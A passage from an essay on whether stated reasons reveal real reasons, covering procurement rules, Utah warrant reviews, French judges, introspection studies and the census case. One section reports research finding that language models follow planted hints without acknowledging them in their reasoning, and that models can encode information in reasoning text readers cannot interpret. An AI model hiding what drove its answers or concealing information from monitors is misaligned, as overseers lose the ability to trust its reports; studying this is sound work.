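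The decline for tribal firms may have a simpler explanation. The law had let agencies give these firms no-bid contracts of any size, while other 8(a) firms generally had to compete for contracts above $4 million, so tribal firms had the most to lose. Stiglitz also suggests they may have held more than their share of awards that officials could not justify. However, GAO found that tribal firms won a growing number of competitive 8(a) contracts at the Department of Defense after 2011.

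In one example, the Army had a ten-year, $397 million no-bid contract for running a base and replaced it with a competitively bid four-year contract for $140 million. The annual cost fell from about $40 million to $35 million, although the Army may not have been buying exactly the same services.

### Reasons that someone will review

The procurement rule combined writing, approval by another official and publication, so the study cannot show which of them changed officials' behavior. Experiments can vary them separately.

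In *Bureaucratic Reasoning*, Stiglitz (2019) ran experiments on fiduciary duty, the duty to act in another person's interest when you have power over their affairs. Having to give reasons strongly deterred people from abusing their position, but mainly when someone would review whether the reasons were reasonable. He also ran a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split money with a partner. Players who had to explain their choice gave the partner more, and the effect seemed particularly strong if they expected a review. Stiglitz (2022), in *Reasoning Dividends*, adds that such procedures raised observers' trust in the decisions.

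The effect of reasons on the person who gives them depends partly on the reviewer. The decision comes before the review, so the person's expectation of review is what matters. An official who learns over the years that nobody reads the explanations, or that the reader approves all of them, would presumably go back to deciding as if there were no review. The experiments did not follow people for long enough to test this.

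In *Do Explicit Reasons Make Legal Intervention More Effective?*, Christoph Engel and Lilia Zhurakhovska (2013) varied only who would read an authority's written reasons. Participants played a public goods game, in which each player can contribute money to a project that benefits the whole group or keep it and profit from what others contribute. One participant acted as the authority, who could fine the others and always had to justify the fines in writing. The justification stayed confidential in one version, went only to the person concerned in another, and went to everybody in a third.

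Authorities imposed smaller fines when someone other than the experimenters would see their reasons, in effect replacing some of the punishment with words. This made the group more cooperative when the reasons were public, but not when only the person concerned saw them.

Participants in a game have much less at stake than officials do, but interviews with officials suggest a similar result. *Credible Reasoning, Contestation, and Dynamic Preference Production*, Bernstein's contribution to a symposium on Stiglitz's book, draws on interviews that she and Cristina Rodríguez conducted with staff from across the federal government. The staff described constantly giving reasons to colleagues, political appointees, the White House, interest groups and courts, and considering the risk of a lawsuit before every important decision. Bernstein concludes that the prospect of review pushes officials to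 consider other people's views. However, people tend to describe their own workplace as thoughtful, and the interviews included no comparison group of officials who did not expect review.

### Judges who write before they decide

Judges' feelings about the people in front of them can influence their judgments. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested whether writing down reasons reduces this influence, in three experiments with serving judges in China. In the first, some judges saw material intended to give them negative feelings about a defendant. Some had to write down their reasons before deciding the case, while others decided without doing so first. The material had significantly less influence on the judges who wrote first.

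Writing may have worked mainly by slowing the judges down. In the second experiment, Liu made judges deliberate for a set period before deciding, and this reduced bias in a similar way. If a compulsory pause is enough, the benefit does not depend on the quality of the text or on anyone reading it. That differs from Stiglitz's finding that reasons work mainly when somebody reviews them. Both results could hold if they concern different failings. A judge influenced by a passing dislike may only need time to notice it, while someone who knowingly takes advantage of another person needs a reason to fear being caught.

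In the third experiment, the judges delegated the writing, as many judges leave the drafting of opinions to law clerks. This made the bias worse. Perhaps judges follow their first reaction more freely when they know somebody else will find the arguments. A reader of the written reasons may not be able to tell whether the judge wrote them before deciding or a clerk wrote them afterwards.

Reasons do not help with every kind of bias. Chen and Libgober (2022), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, gave policy choices to a nationally representative sample of Americans. They asked some people for reasons, some for a simple cost-benefit analysis, and some for both. They then measured three biases:

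- scope insensitivity, which means responding to a large benefit or cost much as one would to a small one
- gain-loss framing, which means taking more risks when a choice is about avoiding losses than when the same choice is about making gains
- partisan reasoning, which means preferring a policy because one's own party supports it

Asking for reasons alone produced a statistically clear improvement only in scope insensitivity. It did "almost precisely nothing" about partisan reasoning, whereas cost-benefit analysis significantly reduced people's support for their own side's policies. The analysis seemed to help because people attempted it, whether or not they did it correctly. It did relatively little about gain-loss framing unless people also gave reasons. Gain-loss framing and partisan reasoning both persisted under every procedure.

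Chen and Libgober suggest that a procedure corrects a bias only if it interrupts the thinking that produces the bias. Cost-benefit analysis may be better against biases that distort how people weigh evidence, while giving reasons may do just as well against biases that come from feelings. Liu's first experiment, which was about dislike of a defendant, fits this idea. The idea is plausible, but it rests on only a handful of biases. The partisan result is the most worrying for government, because many decisions that agencies have to explain are politically divisive. Someone who already supports a policy can usually think of reasons for it without examining it again.

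Blumenau, a political scientist at University College London, asked some survey respondents in Britain to write down reasons before they stated their views on six political issues. Theories of how people form attitudes predict that this should make their views more consistent, more stable and less polarized, but it had very limited effects on all three. These respondents had no duty to anyone else and no power to decide anything, so the result is better evidence about private reflection than about government.

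In most of these studies one answer is clearly better, because nobody defends a judgment that depends on how likable the defendant is. But judges also face cases where a formal rule leads to a result that seems unfair. In *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) note that earlier research on judges' reasons examined biases but not these hard cases. People often expect that having to write reasons will make judges follow the rules more closely. Katz and Zamir tested this in four preregistered experiments, whose plans they recorded in advance.

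The experiments also examined whether giving reasons changes how one decision affects the next. A court that departs from a rule in a hard case creates a precedent, which may tempt a later judge to depart from the rule in an easy case, where following it would not seem unfair. A court that follows the rule in an easy case may make a later judge more reluctant to bend it in a hard one. It is difficult to call any change in these effects an improvement without first deciding whether judges should follow the rule in hard cases, because a more predictable court may also knowingly produce more unfair results.

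### When accountability improves thinking

In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability, meaning expecting to have to justify one's judgment to others. They concluded that it encourages careful, self-critical thinking only when people learn before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it, do not know what their audience thinks, and expect the audience to judge how they reached the decision rather than how it turned out.

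Without these conditions, people have easier ways to satisfy an audience. If they know its opinion, they can adopt it. If they have already taken a position, they can look for arguments that make them seem right, and may end up more convinced of it. An audience that cares only about results gives them little reason to examine their reasoning.

This helps explain why the findings differ so much. Liu's judges wrote before they had a decision to defend, while the partisans in Chen and Libgober's experiment probably had a view as soon as they saw which party supported the policy. Kirstjen Nielsen wrote her DACA memorandum when her department was already defending the decision in court, which is close to the worst case.

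Contracting officers had to justify a no-bid award in writing before they negotiated with the firm, so they knew about the requirement early enough for it to affect their decision. But they also knew that Congress wanted competition, and they could satisfy Congress by choosing it without thinking any harder about the contract. That is acceptable if Congress is right, but it would be a problem if a no-bid award was the better choice and the official avoided it so as not to have to argue for it.

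Agencies that write rules only partly meet the conditions. They know from the start that they will have to explain themselves, they usually cannot be sure which judges will hear a challenge, and those judges look mainly at how the agency reasoned. But an agency has normally published a proposal before it reads the public's comments, so it already has a position to defend when it writes the final explanation. The duty to give reasons may therefore improve the proposal more than it improves the agency's response to criticism.

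### Does the duty slow agencies down?

Since the early 1990s, scholars such as Thomas McGarity have argued that courts and Congress demand so much analysis and explanation that they "ossify" rulemaking. An agency that expects a lawsuit over every gap in its reasoning may take years to finish a rule, or never start. The public is then spared some bad rules but also loses the benefit of rules that would have survived review.

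The fall in large 8(a) awards is evidence for this worry, and the smaller contracts, which did not need justifications, provide a comparison group. But awarding a contract is much simpler than writing a rule. It involves no public comments, and the contracting officer could avoid writing a justification by inviting bids, while an agency writing a rule has no such option.

Researchers disagree about whether stricter judicial review has slowed federal rulemaking, a problem known as ossification. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined the number and speed of federal regulations from 1950 to 1990, a period that includes the years when courts began to enforce the APA more strictly. According to Chen and Libgober, the Yackees consider the fear of ossification more theoretical than real. Richard Pierce replied in 2011 with "Rulemaking Ossification Is Real", but he still supports the strong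 duty to give reasons from *State Farm*.

Counting published rules misses any rule that an agency never attempted. It also shows little about which rules were important. An agency could publish as many rules as before while avoiding the controversial ones that would need the longest explanations.

The time agencies spend on giving reasons is also hard to separate from the time they spend on other procedures. GAO found that the council responsible for the rule requiring justifications for large 8(a) contracts missed its legal deadline by almost 325 days. During that delay, agencies reported 42 no-bid awards above $20 million, worth more than $2.3 billion in total, and did not have to justify any of them. Officials blamed the delay mainly on setting up a process for consulting tribes and Alaska Native corporations, which had good reason to want a say because they stood to lose many contracts.

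## Do written reasons make the people who review them more careful?

Officials may decide more carefully if they expect someone to read their reasons carefully, but the effect will probably fade if they find that readers are careless. American police have to give their reasons to a judge or magistrate whenever they want a search warrant, which happens many thousands of times a year.

An officer who wants to search a home or a phone, or take a suspect's blood, usually has to write an affidavit, a sworn statement of the grounds for the search. A judge then decides whether it establishes *probable cause*, roughly a reasonable belief that the search will find evidence of a crime. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1948 that a "neutral and detached magistrate" must decide this because the officer is engaged in the "competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime." The judge normally hears only the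 officer's side, since a suspect who was warned could hide or destroy the evidence.

### Three minutes per warrant

Utah's electronic warrant system records when a judge first opens an affidavit and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to study 33,465 applications from more than 3,200 officers to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020.

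Judges approved 93% of applications on the first attempt and 98% eventually. Including applications that officers withdrew before a decision lowers these rates to 90% and 97%. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten approvals took less than a minute.

Every application came with written reasons, so the study cannot show whether judges would be more or less careful without them. It does show how much attention judges gave the reasons. Reviews were already quick in a 1985 study by Richard Van Duizend and colleagues, who observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of two minutes and 12 seconds.

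### Careless judges or good applications?

A high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping. Officers want their warrants approved, learn what judges accept, and sometimes ask a prosecutor to check the affidavit first. Probable cause is also a low and vague standard. In a 1982 survey, 166 judges put the certainty it requires at about 45% on average, but their answers ranged from 10% to 90%.

The approval rate can't answer the question, because nobody knows how many of the applications were flawed. Judges turned down about 7 in every 100 at the first attempt. Suppose all 7 were flawed. If 8 in every 100 applications were flawed, judges caught 7 of the 8, and F, the share of flawed applications they accepted, was about 13%. If 21 were flawed, they caught only a third, and F was 67%.

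The median review time is also inconclusive. The median approval took two minutes and 50 seconds, and the median affidavit had 979 words, which an average adult would need about four minutes to read. But about half of a typical affidavit is standard wording, the officer's qualifications and other material that a judge might reasonably skip. The researchers used a language model to pick out the facts, which had a median length of 465 words and would take about two minutes to read. A typical review therefore leaves enough time to read the facts once, but not much time to think about them.

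The researchers also found almost no correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge took to approve it. The coefficient was 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo takes this as a sign that judges are "only doing a perfunctory reading." The low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the recorded time includes any break a judge takes after opening an affidavit, such as for dinner. The longest approval in the main analysis lasted 43 hours, and a few cases like that can hide a real relationship. When the researchers controlled for factors such as the type of crime and the judge's background, every 600 additional words added about a minute. Judges seem to spend longer on longer affidavits, but 600 words a minute is closer to scanning for key words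 than to ordinary reading.

The fastest approvals are harder to defend. The researchers looked separately at 1,863 warrants that judges had approved within a minute, excluding drunk-driving cases and resubmitted applications. Short or repetitive affidavits don't explain the speed. Their median length was 1,008 words, and about half closely matched another affidavit, not much more than the share among approved warrants in general. One affidavit used nearly 2,700 words of dense facts to justify entering at night without knocking. The judge approved it in 46 seconds, which would have required reading about 3,500 words a minute.

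Judges also differed from one another more than their applications probably did. Within the same district, some approved nearly everything while others approved less than 80%, so either the strict judges rejected many sound applications or the lenient ones approved bad ones. Several officers told the researchers that they often hold an application back until a more favorable judge is on duty, so the lenient judges may have received the weaker applications. Most judges reject at least 4% or 5%, which makes colleagues who reject none look suspicious. Maximo Langer, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, finds this argument persuasive. But judges may sincerely disagree about how much certainty probable cause requires, and some of the extreme rates could be due to chance, since the comparison includes judges with only a little over 30 decisions.

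The most direct evidence comes from the warrants. The researchers read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found that several had little or no basis. In one case, officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat, and a judge let them take DNA from both occupants although nothing in the affidavit connected DNA to the crime. The researchers then read 40 of the one-minute approvals, including one in which a judge took 39 seconds to authorize the seizure of "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector." The warrant named no owner or address, so taken literally it covered any phone that fit the description.

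The article does not report how many approvals were unjustified, so readers cannot use it to estimate how many flawed applications get through. Rejected affidavits would show whether judges were right to refuse them, but Utah's agencies apparently delete them within six months.

Judges took a median of nearly seven minutes to refuse, more than twice as long as they took to approve. In principle a refusal should be quicker, because a judge can stop reading once a necessary element is clearly missing. The researchers infer that judges expect to approve and do so quickly if everything looks normal. Typing may account for part of the difference, since judges have to enter a reason only when they refuse.

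The judges turn down 7% of applications and take longer over those, so they are not rubber-stamping in the strict sense. Good applications could explain the high approval rate, but not how someone read 2,700 words in 46 seconds. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges probably catch the worst violations and miss subtler ones, which seems right for the average judge. A few judges, whose median review time was around a minute, may approve almost any application they receive.

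Thorley (2026) lists a follow-up project on whether the time a judge spends reviewing a warrant application is related to how often the search finds what the officer was looking for. If hurried approvals lead to more fruitless searches, it will be harder to argue that judges approved those applications quickly just because they were good.

### The Utah judiciary's objections

The Utah judiciary disputed the study in an April 2026 statement to KSL NewsRadio (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026). The judiciary said it had raised methodological concerns and pointed out inaccurate data almost a year before publication, but the researchers chose not to make its corrections. According to its own data, judges spend about 12 minutes on each warrant on average.

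This average is compatible with a median of three minutes. If nine reviews take three minutes each and a tenth takes 93 minutes, the average is 12 and the median is still three. The researchers' own average was nearly 23 minutes, or about nine after they removed 17 extreme cases. KSL NewsRadio confuses the two measures by calling the researchers' three-minute median an average. The median is the better guide to whether most affidavits get a careful reading, because a few long reviews can raise the average even when most are short.

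Inaccurate data would be a more serious problem, but in the passages that KSL quotes, the judiciary did not say what the errors were. The researchers had already addressed one possible error in their article. Some judges had reported that the software threw them out mid-review, which might make a long review look short. The researchers found no evidence that the clock had restarted, but they admitted that they probably could not have detected a restart in the version of the data they received.

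Judge Todd Shaughnessy had offered other explanations in 2019, when a think tank obtained similar data. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah judges should prove they are really reading search warrants, critics say*, he points out that an officer may have called the judge beforehand, that requests to take a drunk driver's blood are simple, and that one crime scene can produce as many as 70 affidavits that differ by only a sentence or two. The later study answers most of these points. The median approval takes only 21 seconds longer when drunk-driving cases are excluded, and is slightly shorter when near-duplicates are excluded. The timestamps do not show phone calls, but judges told the researchers that they seldom spoke to the officer before deciding. Judges may misjudge their own habits, however, since those who discussed the results with the researchers were shocked that any review took less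 than a minute.

### Would it help if judges had to explain approvals?

The 2019 dispute was about a proposed law that would have required judges to record why they had approved a warrant. A judge would have had to highlight, copy or write down the part of the affidavit that established probable cause. Utah's association of criminal defense lawyers and the think tank, the libertarian-leaning Libertas Institute, wanted the requirement. Brian King, the state representative who planned to sponsor the bill, said he believed judges were doing their job but wanted to reassure the public.

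Michael Drechsel, a court administrator, objected that speed was the wrong thing to measure. He said the important question was whether judges had approved searches without probable cause, and the courts had seen no sign of that. Steven Burton, speaking for the defense lawyers, argued that a judge who approves a sound application without reading it carefully is right only by chance. Drechsel is right to focus on wrong approvals, since those are what harm people. But Burton also has a point, because a judge who signs everything will make few wrong approvals as long as officers send few bad applications, and will offer no protection if the applications get worse.

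The proposal would probably prevent some mistakes better than others. A judge who had to mark the passage that justified taking DNA from two people in a car would have found none. But a judge could copy the first incriminating sentence and miss a fact on the next page that undermines it.

French judges have had to give reasons for their decisions since 1790, and their experience suggests another difficulty. *Reason-Giving in Court Practice* (Cohen, 2012) draws on interviews with seven judges at a French administrative court and ten days of deportation hearings that Cohen observed there with a colleague, all in 2006. In these hearings, a foreigner challenges a deportation order issued by the prefecture, the local arm of the national government. A single judge upholds or cancels the order and explains the decision in writing. The judge must answer every argument the person raised to uphold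 the order, but needs only one good ground to cancel it.

Because upholding an order took more writing than canceling one, a judge whom Cohen calls Judge B prepared for it in advance. Before each hearing, he drafted an opinion against the foreigner, pasting in answers from his own database of reasons. If the hearing changed his mind, he only had to delete what he no longer needed. He canceled about 20% of orders, compared with about 25% for the court as a whole. Cohen suspects that drafting these opinions in advance made him more likely to uphold orders, although he may just have been a stricter judge. Utah judges could comply with the proposed law in a similar way, by keeping a stock paragraph for each common type of warrant.

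### Reasons that protect the judge

The French judges also wrote with their own critics in mind. They most disliked losing an appeal brought by the prefecture. They had a practical reason to avoid such losses, because the chief judge based their yearly grades mainly on the number and nature of appeals against their decisions. With 34 judges to assess, he read their opinions only when somebody appealed.

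Judge C, who said "I over-give reasons," explained that the prefecture can easily attack a three-line opinion but has to respond to each argument in a two-page one. He said that the prefecture rarely dared to appeal against him and that the appeals court very seldom overturned his decisions. Perhaps his decisions were sound, but the prefecture may also have decided that challenging them was too much work, in which case his long explanations reduced the amount of review. The chief judge could not tell which explanation was right by looking at appeals.

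Judges in the same court wrote other reasons to help the person who had lost. Judge F upheld an order against a man who had since moved in with his French partner and was helping to raise her children. By law, F could consider only the man's situation on the day of the order, ten months earlier. F planned to explain this in detail so the man would understand that he had a much better chance of successfully challenging any new order.

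### Reviewers who send decisions back

The French court canceled about a quarter of the orders it reviewed, whereas Utah judges ultimately refused only about 2% of warrant applications. American courts also remand agency decisions because of poor explanations, but Schuck and Elliott's count gives only the share of remands with that cause, not how often courts remand decisions.

The settings differ in several ways. A deportation order, like an agency's rule, comes before a judge only if somebody objects to it. In the French court, the person objecting or a lawyer can speak at a hearing, and the judge must then write an opinion whatever the outcome.

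Someone whose home the police want to search doesn't know about the application and can't point out its faults. A defendant can later ask a court to exclude the evidence, but in a study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties, defendants tried to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69% of all cases. Judges who approve warrants therefore seldom hear about their mistakes, and they usually don't learn whether the search found anything.

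Comparing such different courts cannot show which of these differences matters most. My best guess is the lack of an opponent, since even a conscientious judge can miss a fact that the officer left out.

Utah's refusals were somewhat like remands, because about 70% of the applications that judges refused or officers withdrew at the first attempt were later resubmitted and approved. If officers added missing facts or narrowed the search before resubmitting, the review improved those warrants, and the 98% approval rate doesn't reflect that benefit. The review achieved much less if they changed only a few words or waited for another judge. The drafts that would have shown which was more common were deleted.

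### Reasons and public opinion

Most people who hear an official's reasons can't reject the decision, but their opinion of it still matters to the official. In Stiglitz's experiments, reasons also raised observers' opinion of the decisions. According to Stack's summary, this effect was larger when the person giving the reasons had expected a review, and especially strong for decisions that seemed dubious.

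Stack thinks the experiments offer some reassurance to people who consider reasons essential to legitimate government. The result has innocent explanations. People who expected a review also followed the law more closely, so observers may have noticed that their decisions were better. An explanation also adds more when a decision looks odd. If an agency turns down the lowest bid, for example, people may sensibly change their minds when they learn that the bidder had failed to finish its last two contracts. And observers who already approve of a decision can't raise their opinion of it much.

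But the same result could appear if reasons only changed how readily observers accept decisions, whether sound or not. To tell the difference, researchers would have to check whether reasons raise people's opinion of sound decisions more than of unsound ones.

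## Are the stated reasons the real ones, and does a reviewer need them to be?

People who view a decision more favorably after reading the reasons for it usually assume that those reasons produced it. A reviewer can ask whether the reasons caused the decision, whether they came before it, and whether they justify it, and the answers can differ.

Suppose the prompt for the integral problem had included a note that a mathematics professor believes the answer is option A. The model writes a page of correct working and then answers A. The working supports that answer, but the model may have chosen A because of the note, in which case it would have answered A even if the working had gone wrong. Someone who reads only the working can't tell whether the note caused the answer.

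| Reasoning | Before the answer? | Caused the answer? | Supports the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct working that the model relied on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Working with a mistake that led to a wrong option | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correct working by a model that followed the professor | Yes | No | Yes |
| A proof that another model wrote afterwards | No | No | Yes |

A model's stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects what caused the answer, whether or not the reasoning is correct. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work from the same year by Esakkiraja and colleagues, which found that models settle on answers before generating any reasoning. Reasoning that appears before an answer can therefore still be an after-the-fact explanation.

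### People explaining their own choices

Psychologists have long doubted that people can report what caused their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

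In another of their experiments, students memorized word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Pairs like this doubled the frequency of the expected answers, here Tide, from 10% to 20%. Students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson's theory is that people infer the causes of their judgments from general ideas about what causes are plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than observing them. In one test, students read an extract from a novel, some of them with a vivid passage removed. The passage made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but most of those who had read it said it did, and those who hadn't predicted it would. If the theory is right, a sincere explanation is accurate mainly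 when the real cause is obvious and plausible.

The evidence has limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and the experiments do not show that people can never report accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings result has misled people about introspection because they have not worked out what introspection should be able to reveal.

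Choice-blindness experiments go further, because people in them explain choices they never made. In the original version, researchers asked people which of two faces was more attractive, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. People pointed out only 13% of the swaps, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a trick survey form to reverse people's stated moral opinions. In that study, 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

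But many people may notice the swap and say nothing. Grassi and colleagues asked 41 people to choose between photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. Only ten people spoke up at the first swap, but 31 could identify it afterwards. People's pupils also widened at swaps they had not reported, which suggests they were surprised. In a second experiment with faces, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, so people may really miss some swaps.

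This is good news about self-knowledge, but it doesn't help anyone who has to rely on the explanations. Ten people in the first experiment never reported a swap, and eight of them said they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen. Most of the ten thought the swaps were part of the task. A listener would have heard an ordinary explanation whether the speaker was mistaken or just playing along.

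### Judges who leave out what influenced them

Judges have training and professional reasons to be careful about the grounds for their decisions. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and, separately, legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The two defendants differed in nationality, biography and attitude, according to a blog post, *Decision-making* (2017).

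The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. The share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

A reader could detect this influence only by comparing judges who saw different defendants, not from any single opinion. Some judges would presumably have ruled the same way for either defendant, and their reasons may have been entirely genuine. With 32 judges, the size of the influence is uncertain, but a difference as large as the one observed would be unlikely to arise by chance.

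A similar experiment in China found that most judges left a legal influence, precedent, out of their stated reasons. China's Supreme People's Court forbids courts from citing earlier decisions, other than a small set of official "Guiding Cases", as the basis for a judgment. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) gave each of 48 judges one of three precedents. Among those whose precedent strongly favored the defendant, 60% reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% for the two weaker precedents. The judges spent about three times as long reading the precedent as the statutes, but only 29% mentioned it in their reasons.

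The American judges wrote about a precedent that had no visible effect on them, while most of the Chinese judges left out one that apparently affected them. In both experiments, the opinions followed local ideas of what counts as a proper legal reason. They are therefore useful for checking whether a ruling has an acceptable justification, but much less so for finding out why the judge made it.

### Planting a hint in a model's prompt

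Researchers test models in a similar way, by changing something that should not matter and checking whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions it. The first well-known demonstration was "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" by Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin's team added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. These features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

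"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (Chen et al., 2025) applied the idea to models trained to reason at length, by putting six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. After further training with rewards that increased the models' use of hints, the chains mentioned using them less than 2% of the time.

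Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. Each model first answered a question without a hint and then with one, and every hint pointed to the same wrong option. Some hints applied social pressure, for example by saying that a Stanford professor favored the option or that the model had chosen it before. Others offered a supposed answer key, in one case from unauthorized access to a database. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted option, and then calculated:

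faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Across 10,276 influenced answers, the rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. Results also varied widely by kind of hint. The reasoning acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints about unauthorized access, but only 53.9% of those about the professor and 35.5% of those about the model's own earlier answer.

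These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. Young's main measure used another model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale words, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and accepted any match. On the professor hints, the second method gave a rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% for the main measure. Young's main rate for DeepSeek R1 was 74.8%, almost double what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The percentages are therefore better for comparing models within one study than as a general measure of honesty.

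Young also compared the reasoning traces with the final answers, which are all that some reviewers see. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hints in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, although an answer is usually much shorter than the trace and leaves out most of the working anyway. Either way, a reviewer without the trace would have missed most of the acknowledgments. Young did not test the reasoning summaries that commercial products show.

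Hint experiments may also be too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model might use the hint to choose which option to examine first, then find an argument that actually leads to its answer. Its stated reasoning would be incomplete, but its steps would have contributed to the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found evidence of unfaithfulness on standard questions, without planted hints. One warning sign was a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and changing its style of argument to support both answers. Models trained to reason at length showed fewer such signs but were still not entirely faithful.

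### When the model needs the working

A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it can't do many useful tasks in one step. If it solves an integral correctly only when it writes out the working, the working must contribute to the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) describes a test that Lanham and colleagues built on this idea. They compared a model's answers with and without a chain of thought. If the answer stayed the same, they treated the reasoning as after-the-fact, since the model had not needed it. On eight sets of multiple-choice questions, reasoning changed the answer more often as models grew to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and less often beyond that, apparently because the larger models could answer more of the questions directly. They concluded that reasoning tends to be faithful only when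 the task is neither too hard nor too easy for the model.

The 2024 paper questions whether this test measures faithfulness or just accuracy, and the original result came from a single family of models. But newer work suggests something similar. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes a 2026 study that found two competing routes to an answer, reasoning and recall. When recall dominated, as it did in models trained to imitate larger ones, the model produced plausible reasoning for an answer it had retrieved. Another study damaged individual reasoning steps and found that steps after roughly the first 70–85% of a chain no longer affected the answer.

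This is encouraging because reviewers need the most help with hard problems, where the model is also more likely to need its written reasoning. But reviewers may still not understand the part that matters. Roger and Greenblatt, whom Young cites, showed that models can encode information in reasoning text that human readers can't interpret. Training that rewards only correct answers can also make reasoning less faithful. In one 2026 study, it lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points while accuracy held steady, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*.

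### Why courts rarely ask what an official was thinking

Courts can investigate motives more directly by ordering people to testify, but they rarely order senior officials to do so. The leading case arose from a dispute, worth more than half a million dollars, over the maximum rates that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for firms providing services at the Kansas City stockyards. At trial, the firms' lawyers questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record, whom he had consulted and why he had disregarded a subordinate's memorandum.

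In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this questioning should never have happened. Justice Frankfurter wrote that examining a judge in this way "would be destructive of judicial responsibility", and that agencies deserved the same respect. He asked instead whether the Secretary had considered the relevant market changes and whether the evidence supported his findings, and was satisfied that it did.

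Courts therefore mostly test an agency's reasons as a justification. The *Chenery* rule confines them to the grounds the agency gave when it acted, but an agency can comply without revealing what it really wanted. Frankfurter's argument was about respect between institutions. Nisbett and Wilson's findings suggest another argument for the same rule, since even an honest official under oath might offer only a plausible theory of his own decision.

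### The census question

A *pretext* is a stated reason that hides the real one. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in voting.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court gave different answers on whether the evidence supported Ross's decision and whether his stated reason was the real one. Chief Justice Roberts, the only justice in both majorities, wrote for five justices that the evidence supported the decision and that Ross's explanation was reasonable. He then wrote for a different majority of five that the explanation "seems to have been contrived."

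Ross had begun working to restore the question about a week after taking office, and nothing in the record suggested he was thinking about voting rights at the time. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but thought it was his job to "find the best rationale." The director first tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office in the Justice Department, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division became interested only after Ross contacted the Attorney General himself. Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to its request. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined.

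Someone who read only Ross's announcement would have known none of this. It came out because the government filed a second memorandum showing that Ross had been considering the question before the request. The challengers then demanded the rest of the record, and the government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material, though Ross never had to testify.

Roberts kept the exception narrow. Officials may start with a policy preference and then look for legal support, and a court may not reject a good reason merely because they also had political ones. A court normally needs "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before it can look behind the stated explanation. In this case, the only stated reason appeared to have played no real role in the decision. Roberts wrote that "accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise" and sent the decision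 back, without ruling that a citizenship question was unlawful.

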